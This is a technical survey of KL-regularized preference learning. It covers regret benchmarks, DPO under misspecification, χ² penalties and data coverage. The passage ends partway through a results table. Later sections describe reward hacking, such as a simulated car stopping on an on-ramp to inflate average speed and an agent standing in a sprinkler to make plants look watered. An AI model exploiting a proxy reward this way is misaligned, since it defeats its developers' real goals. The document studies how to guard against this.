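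Liu finds this for sequences of decisions when the learner can query a simulator. If the target ε is below 1/η, the required number of samples grows like η/ε, and otherwise like 1/ε². Someone who uses the penalty only to reach the unpenalized optimum has to choose 1/η smaller than ε, so the number of samples again grows like 1/ε². Liu also proves that a strong enough penalty makes the reference policy nearly optimal before any data are collected. For a single decision with rewards between 0 and 1, the reference policy's regret on J is at most η/8. At η = 0.08, its regret on J in the example is about 0.0009, though it loses 0.46 of true reward. A small ε in a theorem about J therefore means little unless one knows η.

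The √T rate is a worst case that depends on near-ties. When rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the best response leads every other by at least Δ, the shortfall of π* is also at most e^(−ηΔ)/π_ref(a*). This explains why the last row of the table has a shortfall of 0.0002 and a limit of 0.120. Ordinary bandit algorithms can exploit such leads too. Ji and colleagues trace logarithmic regret without a penalty back to Lai and Robbins in 1985, and those logarithmic bounds get worse as the lead shrinks. The KL penalty removes this dependence, but it does so by changing what the regret measures.

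For language models, log(1/π_ref(a*)) may be very large. If a response has 200 tokens and the reference policy gives each one a probability of one half, the logarithm is about 139, and bringing the limit down to 0.1 would take an η of about 1,400. The limit probably overstates the loss, since many wordings of an answer are usually about equally good. If responses with a value of at least g have total probability p under the reference policy, then the expected value of π* is at least g − log(1/p)/η. When one in a hundred responses sampled from the reference policy is nearly as good as the best, log(1/p) is only 4.6. The usefulness of the conversion therefore depends on coverage, which here means the probability that the reference policy gives to good answers.

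### Scoring only the top-ranked response

Gaps between responses also let Kang bound total temperature-zero regret, the reward lost by always giving the top-ranked response, by a constant. For a fixed dataset of n comparisons drawn from the reference policy, the expected loss shrinks like e^(−cn) for some constant c, so cutting it to a tenth takes about 2.3/c additional comparisons instead of ten times as many.

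The proof works by ruling out small mistakes. Besides realizability and the minimum margin under every candidate reward, it assumes that the set of candidates is compact (roughly, bounded and closed). Each candidate then leads either to no loss or to a loss above a fixed minimum. Any candidate that leads to a loss also predicts people's choices worse than the true reward does, by at least a fixed amount. The probability that noise in n comparisons hides a fixed difference falls exponentially in n. In the online setting, the expected losses after an initial period form a shrinking geometric series, so their sum is finite.

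That sum can be enormous. In the online case, the comparisons come from the changing policy, and moving the argument from the reference policy to that policy introduces a factor that depends on η. For pairwise comparisons, with rewards that stay between −B and B after subtracting the reference policy's average, the main term of Kang's bound contains the factor e^(8ηB). With B = 0.5, this is about 55 at η = 1 and about 485 million at η = 5. The offline bound does not contain this factor.

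Kang's simulation results look much better than the theorem's constants would imply. With six possible responses and η between 1 and 3, total temperature-zero regret, averaged over 50 runs, levelled off after about 100 of 200 rounds. In the offline version, an exponential curve fitted the decline in regret better than one proportional to 1/n. The best response led the second-best by at least 0.27 in true reward for every prompt, but the candidate set included a reward that scores all six responses equally, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The margin may be needed only near the true reward, although six responses are a very easy case compared with the range of responses possible in language.

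These rates are for temperature-zero regret, so they do not contradict the slower rates for J. A learner that permanently overestimates B by 0.1 still ranks B first and has no temperature-zero regret, but its total regret on J grows by 0.0058 every round.

Temperature-zero regret also doesn't measure the quality of the responses people receive during learning. In Kang's online procedure, those responses come from the randomized policy, but the regret is calculated for a top-ranked response that the system may never have shown anyone. In the example, at η = 5, the randomized policy would lose 0.226 of true reward per response even after perfect learning. Kang's guarantee is relevant to a product that uses the fitted reward to select its final answer, for instance by sampling many responses and returning the one with the highest score, though the best response in a sample may not be the best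 among all possible texts. For a product that draws one response from the trained policy, the relevant guarantee is the bound on J, converted to true reward.

### When no candidate reward is correct

All of these rates assume that the learner's candidates include the true reward. Hong, Wang and colleagues (2026) remove this assumption in *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification*. They note that "KL regularization changes the benchmark", so existing results about misspecified rewards, which compare the learner with the policy of highest reward, do not carry over directly. Their benchmark is still the regularized optimum for the true reward, even if no candidate in the learner's class can produce it.

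Let ζ be the error of the best candidate at the prompt and response where that error is largest. With N candidates and eluder dimension d, Hong and colleagues prove that total regret on J is at most of order

η · [d · log(N·T/δ) + T·ζ²].

The new term is a loss of about ηζ² per round that more data will not remove, so the bound is no longer logarithmic in T. With ζ = 0.1, η = 5 and a constant of 1, the loss is 0.05 per round, or 500 over 10,000 rounds. For problems with H steps per episode, the corresponding term is multiplied by H³.

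As before, the error is squared because a small mistake in the rewards moves the policy only slightly. A learner that picks the highest-scoring response could lose up to 2ζ per round, or 0.2 in this case. But squaring no longer helps once the limit is converted to true reward. The limit per round becomes ηζ² + log(1/π_ref(a*))/η, which is 2ζ · √log(1/π_ref(a*)) at the best choice of η, so halving ζ halves the limit instead of quartering it. In the example with ζ = 0.1, the limit is about 0.31 at η ≈ 15.5.

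ζ limits what the theorem can certify in two ways. First, the algorithm needs to know ζ in advance, because it adds ζ to every exploration bonus. Hong and colleagues suggest running versions with different guesses and selecting among them, which adds some overhead. Second, ζ depends on the largest error on any response, including responses that the policy would almost never give. If every candidate overrates C by at least 0.5, ζ is at least 0.5, and the extra term at η = 5 is at least 1.25 per round, more than the whole range of the reward. Hong and colleagues leave error measures based on the learner's own responses to future work, as well as heavy-tailed reward errors, where occasional errors are very large.

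Misspecification here means that the learner's class is too simple to reproduce the scores it receives, not that the scores are wrong. If a flawed reward model supplies the scores and the class can reproduce that model exactly, ζ is zero.

### Reasons to value the benchmark itself

None of the conversions would be necessary if J were what people wanted. Some papers choose the regularized optimum as their benchmark mainly by convention, although there are also substantive arguments for it. The stated goal of *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* is to minimize how much users have to edit a model's drafts, but the paper's main theorems measure regret against the KL-regularized policy "following RLHF literature".

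One reason for the penalty is that training on a narrow reward can damage abilities that the reward does not measure. Zhao and colleagues motivate their logarithmic bound partly with this "alignment tax", and they cite a case in which preference training without a penalty lowered scores on two sets of mathematics problems. This is a good reason to limit how far the policy moves, but it is weaker support for this particular penalty, which applies to every departure from the reference policy, whether the departure loses an ability or corrects a flaw.

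The penalty may also offer little protection. By Pinsker's inequality, the average of a score between 0 and 1 that the reward ignores can change by at most √(KL/2). At η = 5, the optimum in the example has a KL divergence of 0.68 from the reference policy, so the limit is 0.58. A success rate of 80 percent could fall to 22 percent without exceeding that limit. To guarantee a change of at most 0.05, the divergence would have to stay below 0.005. J also counts departures from the reference policy only on the training prompts, so if these contain no arithmetic, the penalty does not reflect a loss of arithmetic ability.

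The protection weakens further if the reference policy moves. *On KL-Regularized Policy Optimization* (Zhang, 2026) proposes measuring the penalty from whichever recent version of the model collected the data, which suits systems where data collection lags behind training. If each step reaches its optimum and the next starts from there, each step multiplies the probabilities by e^(η·r) again, so four steps at η = 5 lead to the same policy as one step at η = 20. In the example, this raises the probability of B from 0.55 to 0.9995. The model may therefore move far from where it started even when each step is close to its own benchmark.

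Another argument for the regularized optimum is diversity. The policy with the highest reward usually gives the same response every time, which Zhao and colleagues consider unsuitable for generative models. The regularized optimum spreads its probability over many responses, but its diversity comes from the reference policy. Two equally good responses keep their original odds, so if the reference policy gives one of them 99 times as often as the other, π* does too. π* also still produces worse responses, such as A, which appears 45 percent of the time at η = 5. Someone who values variety among good answers would probably want a different objective, such as one that rewards covering several of them.

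A more principled defence uses Liu's description of the regularized optimum as the result of Bayesian inference, with the reference policy as the prior and e^(η·r) as the likelihood. On this reading, A's tenfold higher frequency than B under the reference policy is evidence for A, which π* combines with the reward. This would justify the benchmark if the reference policy's frequencies were evidence of quality and η matched the strength of the evidence in the reward. The first condition is doubtful for a language model, since a response may be frequent only because similar text is common. Developers also usually choose η by how well the trained model performs, rather than by estimating a likelihood.

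The most common argument for the penalty is that the reward model can't be fully trusted. Zhao and colleagues warn in *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* that a policy trained on reward alone may fill its answers with bold text or emoji. The penalty can help a great deal. In the example, a policy that always gives C, the response with the highest learned reward, earns a true reward of 0. The regularized optimum for the same learned reward at η = 5 earns 0.60, compared with 0.54 for the reference policy.

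However, this argument supports training with the penalty, not judging the result by J. The theorems about J assume that the feedback reflects the true reward, and under that assumption there is no reason to distrust it. If the feedback is misleading, the value of the benchmark depends on η, which the theorems take as given. In the example, the optimal policy for the learned reward has a true reward that peaks at about 0.605 near η = 6.5 and falls just below the reference policy's by η = 10.

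## The best policy in a class, or within the data

The regularized optimum may assign any probability to any response. But a real model can represent only some distributions, and a fixed dataset is informative about only some responses, so many theorems use a weaker benchmark. One is the best policy in a class, which has the highest value among the policies the learner's model can represent. Another is the best covered policy, which has the highest value among those whose responses appear often enough in the data.

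In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, suppose a model can change how often it gives C but always gives A ten times as often as B. Its best policy never gives C and earns an average true reward of 0.545, while always giving B would earn 1. Now suppose the model can represent every policy but the data contain only A and C. The best policy covered by the data always gives A and earns 0.5. A learner with zero regret against these benchmarks therefore earns 0.455 less than always giving B in the first case and 0.5 less in the second. More data would not reduce the first loss, nor would a larger model reduce the second. Both regret bounds hold even when every available policy is bad, because neither limits how far its benchmark falls below the best possible policy.

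### How DPO depends on its policy class

Direct preference optimization (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, treats the policy π as the regularized optimum for some reward. By the earlier formula, that reward equals (1/η) · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant for each prompt. The logarithmic term is the policy's implicit reward. The constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry model, which leaves

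P(y preferred to y′) = σ((1/η) · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − (1/η) · log(π(y′)/π_ref(y′))).

DPO then looks for the policy under which the recorded choices are most likely.

DPO reproduces the result of RLHF only if the policy class contains the regularized optimum for the true reward. The usual derivation ensures this by assuming that the class contains every distribution over responses. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (Viano, Zhou et al., 2026) explicitly states a version of this assumption and notes that even the derivation of DPO's loss needs it. A language model has far fewer parameters than there are possible texts, so it can't represent every such distribution.

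Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, work out what DPO does when the assumption fails. Among the implicit rewards that the class can express, it finds the one that minimizes

Σ n(y, y′) · KL(p*(y, y′) ‖ p_π(y, y′)),

where n is the number of times people compared the two responses, p* is the true probability that they prefer the first, and p_π is the policy's prediction. If some policy in the class predicts every choice correctly, the sum can reach zero and the counts don't matter. Otherwise DPO has to accept errors on some pairs, and it accepts larger errors on the pairs that people compared less often.

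### A fit that lowers the reward

Gopalan and colleagues give an example with three responses: a fair one with reward 1, a good one with reward 2 and a bad one with reward 0. The model has a single parameter θ and gives these responses with probabilities proportional to e^θ, e^(−θ) and 1, respectively. The reference policy has θ = 0, so it gives each response a third of the time and its average reward is 1. A very negative θ makes the good response almost certain, so the class contains policies with average reward arbitrarily close to 2.

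The implicit rewards of the fair, good and bad responses are θ/η, −θ/η and 0, so the model can raise the fair response only by lowering the good one. People prefer the fair response to the bad one 73 percent of the time, and fitting those comparisons raises θ. Fitting either of the other two pairs lowers it. If the fair–bad pair is common enough, its effect outweighs that of the other two, and DPO makes the good response less likely.

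With η = 1, the possible outcomes are as follows.

| Policy | θ | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 1.00 |
| DPO, ten fair–bad comparisons for each one of the other pairs | 0.40 | 0.896 |
| DPO, equal numbers of each comparison | −0.43 | 1.17 |
| Policy in the class with the highest J | −1.0 | 1.42 |
| Limit as θ falls without bound | −∞ | 2.00 |

The first DPO result is worse than no training, even with unlimited comparisons that follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The sign changes when the fair–bad pair is about 3.6 times as common as each of the others. Weakening the penalty does not help, because the comparisons fix θ/η at 0.40. A larger η only moves the policy towards always giving the fair response, and the policy's average reward stays below 1.

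Balanced data improve DPO's result, but it still falls well short of the best policy in its class, on both J and reward alone. Like the restricted classifiers that minimized exponential loss, DPO selects the member of the class that best fits the data, which need not be the one that performs best. RLHF with an accurate reward model does compete with the best policy in the class, because its second stage maximizes J directly. It also cannot reduce the average reward below that of the reference policy. The reference policy incurs no penalty, so any policy that matches it on J must have at least as high an average reward.

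How often this failure occurs depends on where the comparisons come from. If both responses in each pair came from the uniform reference policy, the three pairs would be about equally common. More generally, when reward differences are small and the penalty is strong, drawing both responses from the reference policy makes DPO's fit nearly the same as maximizing J within the class. Each term of DPO's sum is then roughly proportional to the squared error in a reward difference, so with pairs drawn this way the sum is roughly proportional to the variance of the error under the reference policy. Maximizing J for a small step minimizes the same variance. But many datasets contain responses from other models, and then nothing ensures that the pair frequencies will make the two objectives agree.

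*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) compares RLHF and DPO under exact optimization. If only the policy class is too small, RLHF does at least as well as DPO. If only the reward class is too small, DPO remains optimal but RLHF may not. If both are too small, neither method is consistently better.

A larger model removes the problem that Gopalan and colleagues describe, but not a related one that Wills, Li and colleagues analyse in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (2026). DPO predicts each choice from the difference between two scores, so among three responses, its predictions for two pairs determine its prediction for the third. If people prefer the first response to the second 73 percent of the time, and the second to the third 73 percent of the time, the scores imply that they prefer the first to the third 88 percent of the time.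 If the real figure is also 73 percent, no scores fit all three preferences, even though people rank the responses in a consistent order. Wills and colleagues measure the average squared mismatch over triples of responses. They use this average to bound DPO's unavoidable excess loss from above and, when scores and preferences are bounded, from below as well.

Wills and colleagues' guarantee for the resulting policy concerns how often training raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. A policy can do well on this measure while both responses become rarer. If the preferred response falls from 10 percent to 5 and the other from 10 percent to 1, the pair counts as a success, but 14 percentage points of probability have moved to responses outside the pair. They therefore do not treat the measure as evidence of better output.

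### Repairing the fit

Gopalan and colleagues propose a modified algorithm, AuxDPO, that adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of each response in the data. The offsets account for the part of the true reward that the policy class cannot express. Without restrictions, the offsets could fit all the comparisons and leave the policy unchanged, so AuxDPO allows only offsets that would not change the first step RLHF takes from the reference policy.

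In the example, this condition requires the fair and good responses to have the same offset. With an offset of 1.5 for both and θ = −η/2, the implicit rewards equal the true rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The fit no longer has any errors, so the comparison counts don't affect it as long as every pair occurs.

The proof that AuxDPO finds the policy with the highest J in the class applies only when the penalty is strong. At η = 0.1, where the penalty is strong, AuxDPO returns θ = −0.05, close to the best policy in the class at θ ≈ −0.053. At η = 1, where the penalty is weaker, AuxDPO returns θ = −0.5, which scores 1.20, while the best policy for J scores 1.42.

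Gopalan and colleagues also trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama language model on a general preference dataset and tested it on multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. Accuracy was 25 percent before training, 27 percent after DPO and 39 percent after AuxDPO. DPO lowered accuracy in some subjects, including law, where it fell from 27 to 24 percent. These results don't show that misspecification caused DPO's errors, since the offsets in AuxDPO might help for other reasons. A more informative experiment restricted training to small parts of the network. AuxDPO did much better than DPO, as one would expect if the offsets make up for a class that is too small.

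### Coverage

In the example with fair, good and bad responses, the data cover every response. The reference policy gives each one a third of the time, so no policy can give any response more than three times as often as the reference policy does. Gopalan and colleagues point out that DPO can still fail, so good coverage does not make up for a poor policy class. Poor coverage also remains a problem when the class is rich.

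Theorists measure coverage with a concentrability coefficient. One version, for data drawn from the reference policy, is

κ(π) = the average of π(y)/π_ref(y) over responses drawn from π.

The coefficient is 1 for the reference policy. With reference probabilities of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, it is 1.1 for a policy that always gives A, 11 for one that always gives B and 100 for one that always gives C. Among policies with a coefficient of at most 2, the best one gives B 38 percent of the time and earns 0.69.

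The data needed for an all-policy guarantee grows with the largest κ in the class, here 100. A single-policy guarantee depends only on κ for the benchmark, so the factor for competing with B is 11. The difference is much larger for language, where a model could produce countless texts that the reference policy almost never writes. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says uniform coverage is often unrealistic because the learner does not control how earlier data were collected. It adds that uniform coverage may be unnecessary, since the aim is to find one good policy rather than evaluate them all.

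If the data do not cover even the benchmark, its coefficient is infinite. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that no algorithm can then guarantee doing better than the policy that collected the data. This is a worst-case result. When the data contain only A and C, a learner can still improve on a policy that mixes them by always giving A, but it cannot learn that B is better.

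### Why a χ² penalty gives a single-policy guarantee

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) shows that the usual KL penalty is too weak to give a single-policy guarantee, but that a penalty based on the χ² divergence is strong enough. The χ² divergence equals κ(π) up to a constant shift and scale, so penalizing it penalizes poor coverage.

Let ε be the root-mean-square error of the learned reward under the reference policy, after removing the constant that comparisons cannot determine. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error under any other policy π is at most ε · √κ(π). The learned rewards in the earlier table have errors of 0, −0.2 and 1 for A, B and C, so ε is about 0.12. The bound is about 0.12 for always giving A, where the actual error is 0, and about 1.17 for always giving C, where the actual error is 1.

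Now let the learner maximize the learned reward minus κ(π)/η, and call this objective S. Three of the terms that made up the true loss in the earlier identity give its loss relative to a benchmark b:

- Undervaluation of the benchmark, V(b) − S(b), is at most ε · √κ(b) + κ(b)/η.
- Surrogate regret, S(b) − S(π̂), is at most zero, because the learner maximizes S.
- Overvaluation of the learner, S(π̂) − V(π̂), is at most ε · √κ(π̂) − κ(π̂)/η, which never exceeds ηε²/4.

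The last limit does not depend on which policy the learner chose. If that policy is poorly covered, its reward estimate may be badly wrong, but the penalty grows faster than the possible error. With the best choice of η, the three limits add up to

V(b) − V(π̂) ≤ 2ε · √κ(b).

At ε = 0.01, the learner's true reward is at most 0.067 below that of always giving B. If the reference policy gave B only once in a million responses, the limit on this gap would be 20, which is useless because rewards lie between 0 and 1.

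A KL penalty grows too slowly to achieve this. For a policy that always gives one response with reference probability p, the possible error is ε/√p, while the KL divergence is log(1/p). Reducing p from 1/10,000 to 1/1,000,000 multiplies the possible error by ten but raises the divergence only from 9.2 to 13.8.

Huang and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm, χPO, by changing one term in DPO's loss. Where DPO uses log(π/π_ref), χPO uses π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref). For N candidate policies, n comparisons and rewards between 0 and R, they prove that the loss of true reward relative to b is at most of order

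e^(2R) · √(κ(b) · log(N/δ)/n),

multiplied by the range of the implicit rewards. The bound is on true reward with no penalty subtracted. It holds if people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model for the true reward and the policy class contains the optimum for the new penalty. χPO therefore still needs the kind of realizability that DPO lacks in the example of Gopalan and colleagues. The best η also depends on κ(b), which the developer may not know. Without that knowledge the bound grows with κ(b) instead of its square root, so the factor for B rises from 3.3 to 11.

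One of their examples compares the two penalties directly, using four possible responses. The reference policy gives a common response, worth 0.5, half the time, and each of two rare responses once in 2,000 responses. The learner knows that one rare response is worth 1 and the other 0, but not which is which. The fourth response is also worth 0. In about 14 percent of datasets of 1,000 comparisons, neither rare response appears, and the learner may guess wrong. If it does, at η ≈ 32 the KL-penalized policy gives the worthless rare response more than 99.9 percent of the time, while the policy with χPO's penalty gives it about 0.8 percent of the time.

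The KL penalty would work in this case with a smaller η. At η ≈ 7, the loss relative to always giving the common response is only about 0.03. Huang and colleagues provide stronger evidence against the KL penalty by showing that no choice of η works in a more elaborate construction.

Their summarization experiments fit the theory. They trained a one-billion-parameter model and had GPT-4o judge its summaries against a baseline. At η = 20, χPO and DPO performed almost the same after one pass through the data, winning 56.5 and 55.8 percent of comparisons. After four passes, χPO won 48 percent and DPO won 38 percent. After four passes at η = 200, χPO won 51.6 percent and DPO won 0.5 percent. The χ² penalty therefore made little difference at ordinary settings and a very large one when training optimized hard against the learned preferences. The experiments covered one task and a small model, so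 the size of the effect may not hold for other tasks or larger models.

### Data from another source

χPO measures coverage relative to the reference policy, so its guarantee requires the compared responses to come from that policy. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, note that this often fails. The popular UltraFeedback dataset, for example, contains responses from a pool of models that includes GPT-4, whose probabilities outside developers cannot access.

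Barla and colleagues' algorithm, PEPO, replaces the explicit penalty with disagreement between models. It splits the comparisons into several parts and trains a separate policy on each. For each response, it takes the lowest adjusted probability that any of these policies assigns, then rescales these values to sum to 1. A response that only one policy favours therefore remains unlikely. They prove a single-policy guarantee on J that does not require knowing where the data came from.

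The proof covers only finite lists of prompts and responses, with a policy class that can express any policy. Its sample requirement grows with the number of prompts times the square of the number of responses. For 1,000 prompts with 1,000 possible responses each, that factor is a billion, so the theorem offers little numerical assurance about language models. The experiments on UltraFeedback are more encouraging, with PEPO's models beating their starting models in 76 percent of comparisons for Llama and 87 percent for Mistral, against 71 and 83 percent for χPO. Barla and colleagues say that a single-policy guarantee for general policy classes with an unknown data source remains an open problem.

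Viano and colleagues assume that the data also record how much better the chosen response was. Accurate ratings remove the factor that grows exponentially with the reward range, but the paper's main bounds still depend on the coverage of the worst-covered policy in the class. If they add a χ² penalty and assume that the data come from the reference policy, the bounds depend on the benchmark's coverage instead. In practice, they found that this penalty can make training numerically unstable.

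Other recent work uses the regularized optimum as the benchmark, which is easier to cover than the policy with the highest reward. In the three-response example with true rewards, the regularized optimum has a κ of 1.03 at η = 1, 3.6 at η = 5 and 11 at η = 20, so a weaker penalty requires better data. *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026) describes coverage of this one policy as necessary and sufficient for learning it from fixed data. The learner still has to be pessimistic about poorly covered responses. Zhao and colleagues explain in their work on forward KL that earlier methods without pessimism reached the fast 1/ε rate only with coverage of all policies or with an extra factor exponential in η.

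Most of these results assume that the reference policy also collected the data. *Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (2026) drops that assumption for sequences of decisions. The data-collecting policy must still cover every action the reference policy might take in the situations the regularized optimum reaches.

Developers who can collect new comparisons can improve on their initial coverage. If the next comparisons in the three-response example came from the regularized optimum at η = 5, B would appear in 55 percent of responses instead of 9 percent, and the coverage coefficient for always giving B would fall from 11 to 1.8. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (2026) proves that sampling from successive policies can improve coverage in this way. It also shows that developers can compute, before training, an initial sampling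 policy that ensures near-optimal coverage in all later rounds.

### Preferences that no reward explains

The single-policy guarantees above rely on a reward function. Without one, a common benchmark is the minimax winner, the policy with the best win rate against its toughest opponent. Huang and colleagues prove that it is not enough for the data to cover this policy. They construct two problems in which a minimax winner has a coverage coefficient of at most 2, yet every algorithm falls short by a fixed amount in at least one of them, however many comparisons it has.

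Suppose, for example, that the data contain only responses D and E, equally often, and each beats the other half the time. A third response, F, never appears. In one possible world, F always beats D but loses to E three times out of four, which makes E a minimax winner. In the other, D and E swap roles. The winner is in the data in both worlds, but the data are the same, so the learner can't tell which response it is. The learner's best policy is to give each of the three responses a third of the time, and in either world some response beats that policy 58 percent of the time.

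With a reward function, a learner can compete with D or E without data on F, because F's quality doesn't affect theirs. When policies are compared against each other, an opponent missing from the data can determine which covered response is best. Huang and colleagues offer a partial solution, a version of χPO that repeatedly improves a policy against itself. Its guarantee is useful when, for any policy the learner might choose, the data cover an opponent that does nearly as well against that policy as the strongest opponent would. This condition is stronger than covering only the winning policy, but much weaker than covering every policy.

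## The true reward behind a learned one

In the example with responses A, B and C, the learned reward has a correlation of about 0.65 with the true reward under the reference policy. The regularized optimum for this learned reward earns a true reward of about 0.60 at η = 5 but 0.14 at η = 20, compared with 0.54 for the reference policy. Each optimum has zero regret on the objective it maximizes, so regret bounds on these objectives cannot distinguish the two.

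An accurate reward model would rule out the second result. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* proves that when the learned reward equals the true quality of each response, KL-penalized training never lowers the chance that a response exceeds any given level of quality, however weak the penalty. Real reward models have errors, and Lambert reports that the KL penalty was still the most popular way to limit the effects of these errors in 2026. Whether the penalty works depends on how often very large errors occur and which responses they affect.

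### Reward hacking relative to a reference policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) calls a reward a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that a reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimized for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

One case is a traffic simulation in which a few self-driving cars share a road with human drivers. The true goal is short commutes, and the proxy is the average speed of all vehicles. In ordinary driving, a higher average speed means shorter commutes. But a car trained on the proxy alone learned to stop on the on-ramp, which let highway traffic flow freely while everyone behind the car waited indefinitely.

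By this definition, the η = 20 policy in the three-response example is hacking its reward and the η = 5 policy is not, even though it gives the worthless response C 8.5 percent of the time instead of 1 percent. The definition allows the two rewards to differ by any amount on behavior that the reference policy rarely shows. Laidlaw and colleagues consider earlier definitions too strict. Under one such definition, a proxy is safe to optimize only if it is equivalent to the true reward up to scale.

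### Heavy-tailed errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) write the learned reward as true utility plus an error. A quantity is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds t shrinks more slowly than every exponential e^(−ct) with c > 0. They prove that if the learned reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies have arbitrarily high average learned reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

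Suppose an error above t has probability 1/t³. A policy that makes errors above 1,000 occur 1 percent of the time, and otherwise behaves as before, raises the average error by about 15 at a KL divergence of about 0.15. A policy that makes errors above a million occur once in 100,000 responses also raises the average by about 15, but at a divergence of only 0.0003. With light tails, the divergence doesn't shrink this way. If an error above t has probability e^(−t), the same two changes each raise the average error by about 10 at a divergence of about 10.

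If utility itself is light-tailed, a divergence near zero also keeps average utility near the reference policy's. The whole gain in learned reward is then error. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after the maxim that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. They also prove that if errors are instead light-tailed and independent of utility, and utility has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises average utility without limit.

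Independence between error and utility matters here because it isn't enough for the errors to average zero at every level of utility. In an example from the paper, utility follows a standard normal distribution, and the error has a standard deviation of 2 when utility lies between −1 and 1 but is zero otherwise. Selecting responses with ever higher scores then leaves average utility at no more than 1, because the highest scores nearly always come from large errors on responses with middling utility. The three-response example has a similar problem. Its rewards lie between 0 and 1, which rules out heavy tails, but the largest error falls on the worst response.

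Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models of the time, one with 1.4 billion parameters and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were approximately normal, and so were the smaller model's scores for random strings of tokens. Starling's scores for random strings were ambiguous. A search for high-scoring strings found one that scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33. That string was so improbable that producing it 1 percent of the time would require a KL divergence of 13.35 and raise the average score by only about 0.02. The search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, so it could have missed worse cases.

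In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also say that common open-source reward models often look approximately light-tailed on ordinary prompts. To study heavy tails, they had to create them by raising the size of each score to the sixth, eighth or tenth power while keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking of responses but makes rare extreme scores dominate training.

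They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on these scores and evaluated it with a stronger reward model. Under a KL penalty, the evaluation score rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from its starting point. Under penalties based on Rényi divergence, it rose and levelled off. Rényi divergence has an order that controls how heavily it counts large probability ratios. KL is the limit at order 1, and order 2 gives log(1 + χ²). The penalty had the same weight at every order, but Rényi divergence never falls as the order rises. Higher orders therefore penalized any given policy at least as heavily as lower ones, and some of the benefit may have come from a stronger penalty.

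Zhang and colleagues also prove that limiting Rényi divergence caps how much the average learned reward can rise, even for a broad family of heavy-tailed rewards. This cap does not imply that the true reward improves.

If reward models are mostly light-tailed, heavy tails probably don't explain the reward hacking that researchers have observed. Kwa and colleagues instead attribute it to dependence between error and utility, because optimizing for high error may activate features that people dislike.

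### A lower bound from correlation

Laidlaw and colleagues prove a bound that requires neither independence nor light tails. Let z be the true reward minus its mean under the reference policy, divided by its standard deviation under that policy. Let z̃ be the learned reward standardized in the same way, and let r be the correlation between z and z̃. Under the reference policy, z̃ − r·z has mean 0 and variance 1 − r².

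Under another policy π, the average of this difference equals the reference-policy average of (π/π_ref − 1) · (z̃ − r·z). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is at most √((1 − r²)·χ²). Here χ² is the reference-policy average of (π/π_ref − 1)², which equals the coverage coefficient κ(π) minus 1. Rearranging gives

true improvement ≥ (1/r) · [learned improvement − √((1 − r²)·χ²)],

where both improvements are over the reference policy and in standard deviations. The bound applies to any policy that gives only responses the reference policy sometimes gives. In terms of the earlier four-term identity, it limits how much more the learned reward overvalues the learner than it overvalues the reference policy.

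In the example, the standard deviation is 0.153 for true reward and 0.098 for learned reward. The bound gives the following results for the two KL-penalized policies.

| | η = 5 | η = 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned improvement, in standard deviations | 0.98 | 4.48 |
| χ² | 1.06 | 72.4 |
| Guaranteed change in true reward | +0.045 | −0.47 |
| Actual change in true reward | +0.059 | −0.40 |

The bound therefore distinguishes the two policies, which regret could not do. Applying Cauchy–Schwarz directly to the error in the learned reward would give a bound of −0.024 at η = 5, which certifies nothing. The bound that uses the correlation is better because it allows for a difference in scale, and here the learned reward understates how much B improves on A.

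A developer can also maximize the bound itself, which amounts to replacing the KL penalty with a multiple of √χ². In the example, the resulting policy gives B 82 percent of the time and C 18 percent. Its true reward is 0.825, while no KL-penalized policy for the same learned reward exceeds about 0.605. The χ² penalty strongly discourages raising C from 1 percent to a large share, but it allows a large increase in B, which started at 9 percent.

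### Results in five simulated tasks

For sequences of decisions, the bound uses occupancy, the share of time a policy spends in each situation taking each action, with later steps counting for less. The usual penalty compares only action probabilities in each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that this penalty cannot guarantee an improvement in true reward, whichever of a broad family of divergences it uses.

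Small differences in action probabilities accumulate over many steps. Suppose a policy has a 0.1 percent chance at each step of entering a bad situation that it can't leave. After 1,000 steps, the probability that it has entered is 63 percent. Raising the per-step chance to 0.2 percent hardly changes the action probabilities, but it raises that probability to 86 percent. For a language model that writes a single response, penalizing action probabilities has the same effect as penalizing occupancy.

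Laidlaw and colleagues tested both kinds of penalty in five tasks. The first was the traffic simulation. The second was setting lockdown levels in a pandemic, with a proxy that left out political costs. The third was giving insulin to simulated diabetes patients, with a proxy that put the cost of insulin first. The fourth was watering tomatoes in a toy world where standing in a sprinkler made every plant look watered. The fifth was RLHF, with a small reward model as the proxy and a much larger one in place of the true reward. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, in thousands for traffic and insulin.

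| Task | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
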